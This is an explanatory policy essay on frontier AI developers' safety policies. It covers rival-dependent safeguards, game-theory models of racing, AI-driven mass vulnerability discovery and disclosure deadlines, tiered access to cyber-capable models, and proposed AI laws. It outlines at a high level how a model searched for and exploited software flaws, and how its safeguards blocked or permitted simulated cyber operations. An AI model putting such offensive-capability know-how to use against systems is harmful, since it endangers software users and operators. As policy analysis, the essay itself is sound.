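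They became more positive because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Anthropic could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it an incentive to argue that its model added little risk, or it could drop the promise openly and publish more. They preferred the second option, and thought the risk reports and Roadmap partly made up for losing the promise. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

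Karnofsky does not regret the change. He helped METR develop this kind of policy in 2023, and says the main aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never one of them. He thinks a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He does not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in saying so.

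He does see benefits in the old commitments. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to certain jailbreaks without them, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He thinks public goals can have the same effect if they are ambitious but achievable. Early results from the Roadmap are consistent with this, though Anthropic has so far reported meeting goals that it chose partly because it could reach them.

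In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes, so readers have to trust the company. The same was true of the earlier versions, but many people had relied on them, and thezvi regards the change as a broken promise. Nathan Calvin, who had rejected OpenAI's reading of its own policy in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, later included version 3 in a list of criticisms of Anthropic.

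Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a reply to Calvin, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei argued that a company has far more influence over the industry's standards if it is at the frontier. He also listed safety measures that had lost Anthropic business. Its biology filters block so much legitimate research that biologists joke about them, and competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some business even when its rivals don't. It also shows why the company might be reluctant to promise in advance to give up much more.

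On balance, GovAI's view seems right, given how little the old promise was likely to achieve. Anyone who hoped to build an agreement on that promise loses the most. A rival that would pause if Anthropic did can no longer cite an unconditional promise from Anthropic, and has to judge whether the conditions in the appendix are likely to be met.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind adjust to rivals

OpenAI's safeguards can also depend on competitors. Since April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* has allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information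 to support that claim.

OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that already exists from other companies' releases when it makes ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version on September 1.

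Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines acceptable risk partly by what rivals do. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. It can also judge its security for model weights adequate if that security matches or exceeds what other developers use for comparable models. The passage does not require the company to announce that it has relied on such a comparison. Google DeepMind also says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

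Suppose a careless developer released a model that gave expert help with biological weapons. OpenAI could weaken its own filters, as long as it kept them stronger than the careless developer's and said so. Google DeepMind could decide that its own model made little difference to the risk. Anthropic has promised to keep its existing biological protections regardless, but it could cite the careless developer's release to justify going ahead with a model that was dangerous in other ways. Each decision might be reasonable in isolation, but each new release would add to the background risk against which the next developer judged its own model, so standards could gradually fall. OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay stronger than its rival's slows this process but does not stop it.

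### When disclosure makes care worthwhile

Clauses like these make one developer's behaviour depend on what it believes about another, and published policies can change those beliefs. A simple game with invented numbers shows how much the beliefs would have to change to affect behaviour. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast, and the table shows what a developer gains from each combination.

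| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer is fast** | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both are careful. But a developer that is careful alone gets nothing, perhaps because it loses its customers and researchers to the rival.

If the rival is careful with probability *p*, being careful gains 4*p* on average, and being fast gains 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Being careful is therefore at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival equally likely to be careful or fast will choose to be fast, even though it would prefer both to be careful. Economists call this an assurance game, because each side would cooperate if it were sure enough that the other would too.

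Now suppose that 90% of careful developers publish a good safety policy. Fast developers can write one too, so suppose that 80% of them do. If the rival publishes a good policy, the probability that it is careful rises from 0.5 to:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

That is still well below 2/3, so the policy changes nothing. If audits exposed most of the fast developers, and only 30% of them could still present a good policy, the result would be 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and being careful would become the better choice. The change happens when 45% of fast developers can present a good policy, because a careful developer is then exactly twice as likely as a fast one to have one.

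The starting belief also matters. If a developer initially gave its rival only a one-in-three chance of being careful, the same audits would raise that estimate to 0.6, and the developer would still choose to be fast.

Real policies seem closer to the unaudited case. Most leading developers publish one, including xAI, whose policy received a D from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Outsiders can therefore infer little about how careful a company is from the fact that it has a policy, though they may learn more from the details.

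Good information can also make a developer less careful. A developer that began with a belief of 0.7 would choose care without any disclosure. If the audited rival then failed to produce a good policy, the belief would drop to 0.25 and the developer would choose speed instead. OpenAI's clause on rivals allows for something similar.

The example is simplified to two developers who choose once, and the rival has already decided. In reality, the rival is also trying to guess what the first developer will do, so both need reassurance, and each needs to know that the other has received it. A published policy may also change after a competitor has relied on it.

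The result depends most on the reward for being fast alone. If that reward is 5 instead of 3, a developer gains more by being fast whether its rival is careful (5 against 4) or fast (2 against 0). No disclosure can then make care worthwhile, because a developer would do better by being fast even if it were certain that its rival was careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes its best choice but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

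Penalties could help where information cannot. If every fast developer lost 1.5, being careful would again be the better choice once the chance that the rival was careful reached one half, and audits would become useful. The penalty would have to be large compared with the value of winning, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is probably far too small.

Karnofsky thinks even the prisoner's dilemma is too optimistic a model of the competition between AI companies. In that game, both sides would rather both be careful than both rush, so both would gain from an enforceable agreement. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, though he acknowledges this could change.

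Software vendors rarely face this problem when they repair a vulnerability. A patch protects a vendor's customers whether or not its competitors release one, so the vendor can act without trusting its competitors. Anthropic's third conditional commitment is similar, since a better safeguard that costs no more is worth adopting regardless of what other developers do.

### When knowing a rival's capabilities adds to the danger

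The game above concerns how careful a rival is, but developers can also learn how capable their rivals are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI, and found that a disaster can become more likely when the teams know more about one another's capabilities.

Each team gets a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's chosen level of safety. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team dislikes a rival winning safely. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

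In one case of the model, two teams have full enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 1/2 in equilibrium, and the probability of disaster is 50%. A team that chose slightly more safety would lose more from its lower chance of winning than it would gain from a safer victory.

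If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because with any more the other team could overtake it by choosing less safety. A team that is 0.2 ahead, for example, chooses a safety level of 0.2. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the average probability of disaster rises to 67%. If the teams learn that they are exactly level, disaster is certain.

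This finding depends on strong assumptions: there is a single winner, capability and safety completely determine which team it is, the teams cannot make binding promises, and each team chooses its level of safety without seeing its rivals' choices. Several frontier developers have so far released AI models within months of one another and stayed in business, so their contest is less final than the one in the theoretical model. A race to automate AI research might resemble the theoretical model more closely if the first company to succeed could quickly pull away from the rest.

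Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed one of these assumptions in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, a team that performs better is more likely to win but not certain to. They call a race more decisive if a small advantage raises the chance of winning more, and they found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

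They also found that revealing capabilities gives teams less reason to cut corners if they discover they are far apart, and more reason if they discover they are close. Publishing capabilities may therefore raise or lower overall risk, depending on the race.

### Disclosing capability and disclosing safety effort

These models give reason to distinguish disclosure of capability from disclosure of safety effort. The first covers what an AI model can do, including how close it is to a dangerous threshold. The second covers what the developer does in response, including the safeguards it uses, how well they work and when they have failed. Evidence of a rival's safety effort can provide the assurance that the careful-or-fast game requires, while evidence of its capability shows how close the race is, which may be reassuring or alarming.

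Frontier developers usually give competitors information about the state of the race and about their own safety efforts in the same publication. According to SC Media, the August risk report revealed that Anthropic was using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The same report also disclosed the gap in the biological filters.

Policies that tie safeguards to thresholds make the two especially hard to separate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the company's Astra model needed stronger safeguards because it was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement also revealed that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

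Anthropic's conditional commitments depend on information about both its competitors' capabilities and their safety effort. One commitment applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead, and Anthropic needs evidence about competitors' capabilities to know that it does. The race models support the idea behind this commitment, since a leader that knows it is far ahead has room to be careful. But the commitment would lapse if a competitor revealed that it was close behind. The promise to match careful competitors depends mainly on evidence of their safety effort, so a rival that wanted to hold Anthropic to it would have to publish details of its safeguards that Anthropic could check.

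One solution is for an independent evaluator to examine a model's capabilities in confidence and publish only a judgement on whether the safeguards are adequate. Competitors would then learn more about a developer's safety than about how far ahead it is. Some information about capabilities would still get out, because a statement that a company had adequate safeguards for automated research would reveal that it was close to automating research. Secrecy would also leave governments and potential victims less time to prepare. An agreement to limit the pace of research would require developers to prove something about their capabilities, at least to whoever enforced it.

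California's confidential summaries of internal risks are a partial version of this arrangement, but each developer writes its own, and its competitors learn nothing about its safeguards.

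## Spring 2026: AI models that find software vulnerabilities in bulk

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. It gave access only to selected defenders and reported flaws privately to the people who could repair them. Anthropic thus tried a middle course between hiding a dangerous capability and disclosing it in full.

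### AI developers start reporting other people's flaws

OpenAI had published rules for this kind of reporting in June 2025. According to its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), its systems had already found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. OpenAI expected later models to find more flaws, and more complex ones that would take longer to repair, so it set no deadline.

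OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lists ecosystem security as its first principle. When OpenAI finds a flaw, it initially tells only the maker of the software, and it usually publishes only if the maker agrees. It can publish without agreement if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the maker has not acted diligently. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software itself. Anyone who finds a flaw can protect themselves first, but this advantage is much larger for a company that finds thousands of flaws.

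By December 2025 OpenAI was privately testing Aardvark, an AI agent that scans code for flaws and proposes patches. It planned to offer Aardvark free to some non-commercial open-source projects, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

Google's AI bug-finding project, Big Sleep, is a collaboration between Google DeepMind and Project Zero. In July 2025 both teams began a trial of early public notices (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, they would publish the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline's expiry date, but no technical details.

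These notices are mainly for companies further down the supply chain, such as phone manufacturers, which can then ask whether a fix is coming. A similar notice about a model flaw could prompt rival AI developers to ask for details, without itself showing attackers how the flaw works.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners that would use the model for defensive work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The named partners included AI competitors of Anthropic, such as Google and Microsoft, but not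 OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic searched for flaws:

1. Researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet.
2. Claude ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain flaws.
3. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each concentrating on a different file. A copy would read the code, guess where a flaw might be and run the program to check.
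4. Another copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and serious enough to matter.

The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings.

Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessors at turning flaws into attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

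The model gained this ability from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than from specific training, so Anthropic's rivals could expect their own models to acquire it too. On June 2, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also added about 150 organisations to the project, including power, water and healthcare providers. The partners therefore had a head start of perhaps a year to repair what they found.

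### How many flaws reached a repair

In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. Anthropic's dashboard gives the position for open-source software on November 2:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
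| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, or 1.7% of all the candidates. The 1.7% figure is closer to April's, though the two may not cover exactly the same software. It suggests that seven months of work had barely reduced the unpatched share of what the models found. However, some of the reports were recent, and many of the candidates may turn out to be false alarms or duplicates.

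Human review was the slowest step before reporting. The outside firms found that 94% of the candidates they reviewed were real, but many confirmed flaws were waiting because the firms and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report them. The firms had reviewed 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without the same independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues had written that outside contractors validated every report before it was sent, and had promised to announce in advance if they relaxed this rule.

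Glasswing partners found far more flaws in their own systems, verifying at least 129,000 between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. A count of flaws found does not show how much safer the partners' systems became.

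### Proving possession of a secret

Anthropic wanted credit for findings it could not safely describe, so it published cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, of them. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. The same document always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash, or to write a second document with the same hash.

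Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company writes up each finding in a standard format, including the flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic then calculates a hash of the document with SHA-3-512, a public method, and lists the hash in a ledger. Once the disclosure period ends, it publishes the original document so that anyone can recalculate the hash. If the result matches the ledger, Anthropic must have had that exact text when the hash appeared. Before publication, an attacker trying to guess the contents would have to reproduce the whole document character for character.

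The hash does not prove that the flaw is real or serious, and readers can check this only after publication. It also does not prove the date in the ledger, because Anthropic takes the date from its own records and sometimes calculates the hash after that date. An outsider with an old copy of the ledger has better evidence of the date. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, so outsiders can see when a finding has not been revealed, but they cannot tell what was in a finding that Anthropic withdraws before revealing it.

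Critics have already used the ledger. About three weeks after the dashboard launched, the security firm VulnCheck identified ten findings that were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. By November, Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had passed the deadline.

A developer could use the same method for safety tests on an unreleased model. It would publish a hash of the results immediately and the results themselves after release, which would prevent it from rewriting them. Competitors would learn nothing about the model's capabilities in the meantime. But outsiders might never have enough access to the model to repeat the tests.

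### Three policies on disclosure

The leading developers disagree about how long to keep a flaw secret. Project Zero dropped its 90+30 rule on November 13, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Three days later, Anthropic also announced shorter deadlines, which appear in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's policy still has no fixed deadline.

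| | Anthropic, for reports from January 1, 2027 | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, 7 if attacks have begun | None | 90 days, falling to 60 on February 2, 2027 and 30 on January 3, 2028; a separate Google policy covers flaws already under attack |
| Extensions | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress, or 7 if attacks have begun; longer in special cases | Not needed | No grace period; rare exceptions for hardware |
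| Human check before a report | A researcher generally confirms each finding | A security engineer reviews every report | The team files only flaws with a demonstrated security impact |
| Published early | A hash, then the severity once the maintainer has the report | Usually nothing | Under the 2025 trial, the vendor, product and dates within about a week |
| Technical details | Some at the deadline or when a patch appears; full details generally 30 days after the patch | Usually when the maker agrees | At the deadline, whether or not a patch exists |

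As an exception to its rule on human checks, Anthropic's new policy does not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from its open-source scanner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

Google and Anthropic shortened their deadlines mainly because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a particular flaw on their own, they have about a 14% chance of finding it during a three-month embargo. If better models raise the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month chance rises to 66%, making a one-month embargo much safer than a three-month one.

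But a shorter deadline helps only if the benefit of faster repairs outweighs the danger of publishing flaws that are still unpatched. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), vendors warned Project Zero that a shorter deadline might lead them to fix its findings before more dangerous flaws that others had reported, and that some vendors might give up trying to meet it. Project Zero responded by introducing the change in stages.

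Some evidence suggests that 30 days is achievable. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Project Zero engineer Natalie Silvanovich says that volunteer-run projects fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. A far smaller share of the flaws Anthropic reported had been fixed, but Anthropic had reported far more of them, and outsiders had not checked most of its reports. A month may be enough to fix a few well-documented flaws but much too short to fix hundreds.

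Google and Anthropic also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Google's Project Zero argues that all flaws should have the same deadline, because attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. Project Zero is right about the likelihood, but the expected damage also depends on what attackers could do with the flaw, which supports Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws. Google's rule has the practical advantage of avoiding arguments about severity.

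### Why volume strains the system

Handling even one report takes time. AI can help, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches. But the maintainer still has to decide whether to trust a patch, and many maintainers of widely used software are volunteers.

Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. VulnCheck counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, ITPro reports. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that under Project Zero's new policy maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. This protects maintainers but leaves more known flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue.

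Duplicates waste some of this effort. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's reward programme for outside researchers receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. Anthropic discovered many duplicates even among its own reported findings, which is why its totals fell between October and November.

Duplicate reports also suggest that attackers may find the same flaws, since they may be running similar searches. In May, a participant in an open-source security discussion archived by Openwall (2026) was tempted to assume that others could easily rediscover any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. This would save maintainers the work of keeping the flaws secret, but users would lose any protection the secrecy still gave them.

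Patches also show attackers where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out how to attack anyone who has not updated. This used to take skill and time. Project Zero now assumes, as a rough approximation, that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears, so it no longer waits 30 days after a patch to publish the technical details. Anthropic still waits, to give users time to install the patch, but has shortened the wait from 45 days to 30.

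### Public money and shared teams

In June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to fund national cybersecurity agencies and coordinated defence bodies to handle 10 to 100 times the current volume of disclosures, with a turnaround of less than seven days. The request was part of a broader framework for regulating frontier AI. Anthropic also wanted standards bodies to reconsider disclosure deadlines, and it wanted a legal safe harbor for AI developers that share jailbreak data, threat intelligence and defensive research with one another.

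The figures are hard to evaluate because Anthropic did not say what the seven days would cover. An agency might verify a report and pass it on within a week if it had enough staff and good tools. Getting a patch written, tested and installed on a power grid in that time would be much harder. Anthropic also asked for government-funded research into automated patching, which suggests it did not expect extra staff to be enough.

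One argument for spending public money to process flaws that AI companies find is that the flaws already existed, and attackers would find many of them anyway. Another is that public coordination would also serve people who find flaws without an AI company's help. But developers profit from selling the tools, so they should probably pay a substantial share. Glasswing launched with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

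On June 25 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared security response team that gives critical open-source projects a single disclosure process. *Policy Pulse* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the team's roughly 20 founding members. This cooperation between rivals is useful, and it is easy to agree on because they all depend on the same open-source software and none of them has to hold back a model.

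Governments were also changing how vulnerabilities are reported and catalogued. From September 11, manufacturers selling in the EU would have to report vulnerabilities that attackers were actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning of them. *Policy Pulse* reported in June that a proposed amendment to the annual US defence bill would give CISA legal authority over the CVE programme, which assigns reference numbers to software flaws.

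### Who gets the head start

Project Glasswing's early rules protected the partners better than everyone else. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that participants initially had to keep their discoveries confidential. According to Quartz (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been pressing privately for findings to be shared beyond the partners.

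Anthropic changed the rules that month to let partners share findings if they followed responsible disclosure practices. Tech Brew reports that, according to a spokeswoman, partners had originally asked for the confidentiality. This was understandable, since a company would not want other participants discussing its unpatched flaws. But the organisations left out, which might have needed a warning, had no say in the terms.

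OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published three weeks after Glasswing began, argued against limiting the best tools to any small group of approved partners, because attackers would not wait. OpenAI proposed to expand Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders more capable and less restricted models. It also proposed to reach small hospitals and water utilities through security companies and other intermediaries, and to share signs of abuse with other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

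The case for limiting a vulnerability-finding model to a small group of users is strongest at first. A partner that maintains a major operating system can protect hundreds of millions of people with one patch, while each additional user makes misuse or a leak more likely. Anthropic said in June that it lacked safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally, and that as far as it knew, so did every other developer. The case weakens as other companies develop similar models, because people outside the group then have to defend themselves against capable attackers without having the best tools.

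Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach. On October 6 it merged Glasswing with its existing programme for vetted security professionals and created three levels of access:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Companies, public bodies, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individuals cannot apply.
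- **Specialized Access** has the fewest restrictions and is for a small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government.

The level of access makes a large difference. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multistage cyber operations, five times each. Without special access, the model's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded, and with Red Team Access, 34 did. If Anthropic denies a security tester special access, the tester may therefore be unable to check whether a client could withstand an attack that a less restricted model would make easy.

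OpenAI's programme is meant to be broader, but OpenAI also decides who qualifies. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, says that "no single company should control the future". It asks frontier developers to provide model access, money, private disclosure and verified fixes, and governments to speed up trusted access programmes. It sets no amounts or dates, so nobody could show that a company had failed to do its part.

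A developer needs some control over access, since it knows the model best and may be responsible if a user causes harm. Involving the government provides a check on favouritism but could also bring political disputes into the decision. *Coordinated Disclosure* (2024) proposed a reporting system that would give governments, AI companies and other defenders early information about capabilities useful for both attack and defence. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for projects like Glasswing.

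Safety policies could settle some of these questions before a model crosses a threshold. A developer could publish the criteria for early access, name someone outside the company to hear appeals, and set a deadline for sharing its findings with everyone else. Rivals should be able to qualify on the same terms as other defenders, at least for information about flaws in software they use.

This approach works best for software because defenders can often fix a vulnerability within weeks. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, public health agencies would also benefit from early warning, but vaccines and protective equipment take longer to prepare than patches. The developer might have to restrict the model for much longer, even after competitors had released their own.

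## June 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI ask for more than transparency

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety policy but cannot stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview in April, but a less cautious company could have put a similar model on general sale. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed stronger federal laws that would have outsiders check developers' work, but only Anthropic suggested ways for the government to block a model.

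### Why Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough

Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's reasons in a June 10 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law written that early might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore asked for disclosure first, so that legislators could use published tests and incident reports to decide which dangers needed precise rules.

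Amodei thinks the evidence now exists. His main example is Mythos Preview, and he believes serious biological risks may follow soon. He wants the government to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. He says even this may be too weak if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

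Mythos Preview is good evidence that the danger is real. A well-written system card would not have protected anyone's software if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. The model is weaker evidence that disclosure laws give legislators the facts they need, because Anthropic chose to announce what it could do. The comparison with aircraft also makes AI testing sound more mature than it is. Engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail, but there is no accepted way to measure how likely a developer is to lose control of a model.

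### What Anthropic would require

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework with the essay. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For example, it would apply in full to a start-up with no revenue that spent $1.2 billion a year on AI research and development and trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which SB 53 would not cover. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

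Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could make the other three worse

Anthropic's 2025 proposal also named chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not cyberattacks. Adding cyberattacks makes sense after Mythos Preview, but the wording needs work because Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs throughout.

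The safety policy would still be public. It would identify the models it covers, the corporate officer responsible, the tests and safeguards for each risk, and the process for changing the policy. Each year the company would certify to the agency that it had followed the policy, and it could face civil penalties for a material misrepresentation.

Anthropic wants each developer to publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover all the models the developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The public version would have to let a reader reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. Anthropic already publishes such reports every three to six months, so this duty would probably be a bigger burden for its competitors than for Anthropic.

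The rule on system cards is narrower than in 2025, when Anthropic wanted a card for every new model. A developer would now need one only for a model on general release, and only if that model was materially more capable than its predecessors in one of the four risk categories or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. The rule would not have required a system card for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Without one, the public might have had to wait up to six months for the next risk report.

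In these public documents, companies could redact trade secrets, details that would materially compromise public safety, national security or the model's security, and anything another law required them to withhold. They would have to note the nature of each redaction.

Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days of discovering them. The agency would share the reports with other federal agencies and the national laboratories, and the reports would be exempt from public-records laws. Anthropic's definition of these incidents closely follows California's, except that developers would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt.

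The largest addition is the independent evaluator. Within six months of the law's enactment, every covered developer would have to start engaging at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, examine the most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review covering:

- whether the risk report contains enough information
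- how rigorous its analysis is
- whether the redactions were appropriate, and how much they matter
- whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, especially about the overall level of risk

The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the company's conduct during the review. Anthropic's proposal goes much further than its own safety policy, which requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. To keep companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random, and that a common industry fund pay them. It concedes that a mature supply of evaluators does not yet exist.

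Anthropic is less definite than Amodei about blocking models and offers legislators several options. The agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time and access. It could also act if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The remedies range from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Legislators could require the agency to seek these remedies in court.

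They could also forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. This would limit political interference, but a developer that honestly reported a high risk could then have a release blocked because of its own report. Holden Karnofsky described the same pressure to understate risk under Anthropic's old promise to pause. A good evaluator would reduce this pressure, because its separate finding could also trigger action.

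### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

OpenAI based its proposal on three state laws: SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Davis Polk. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

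The amendments brought New York's law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety policies and transparency reports. New York also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers will share the cost of administering the disclosure rules and must file a statement, which for private companies includes ownership information.

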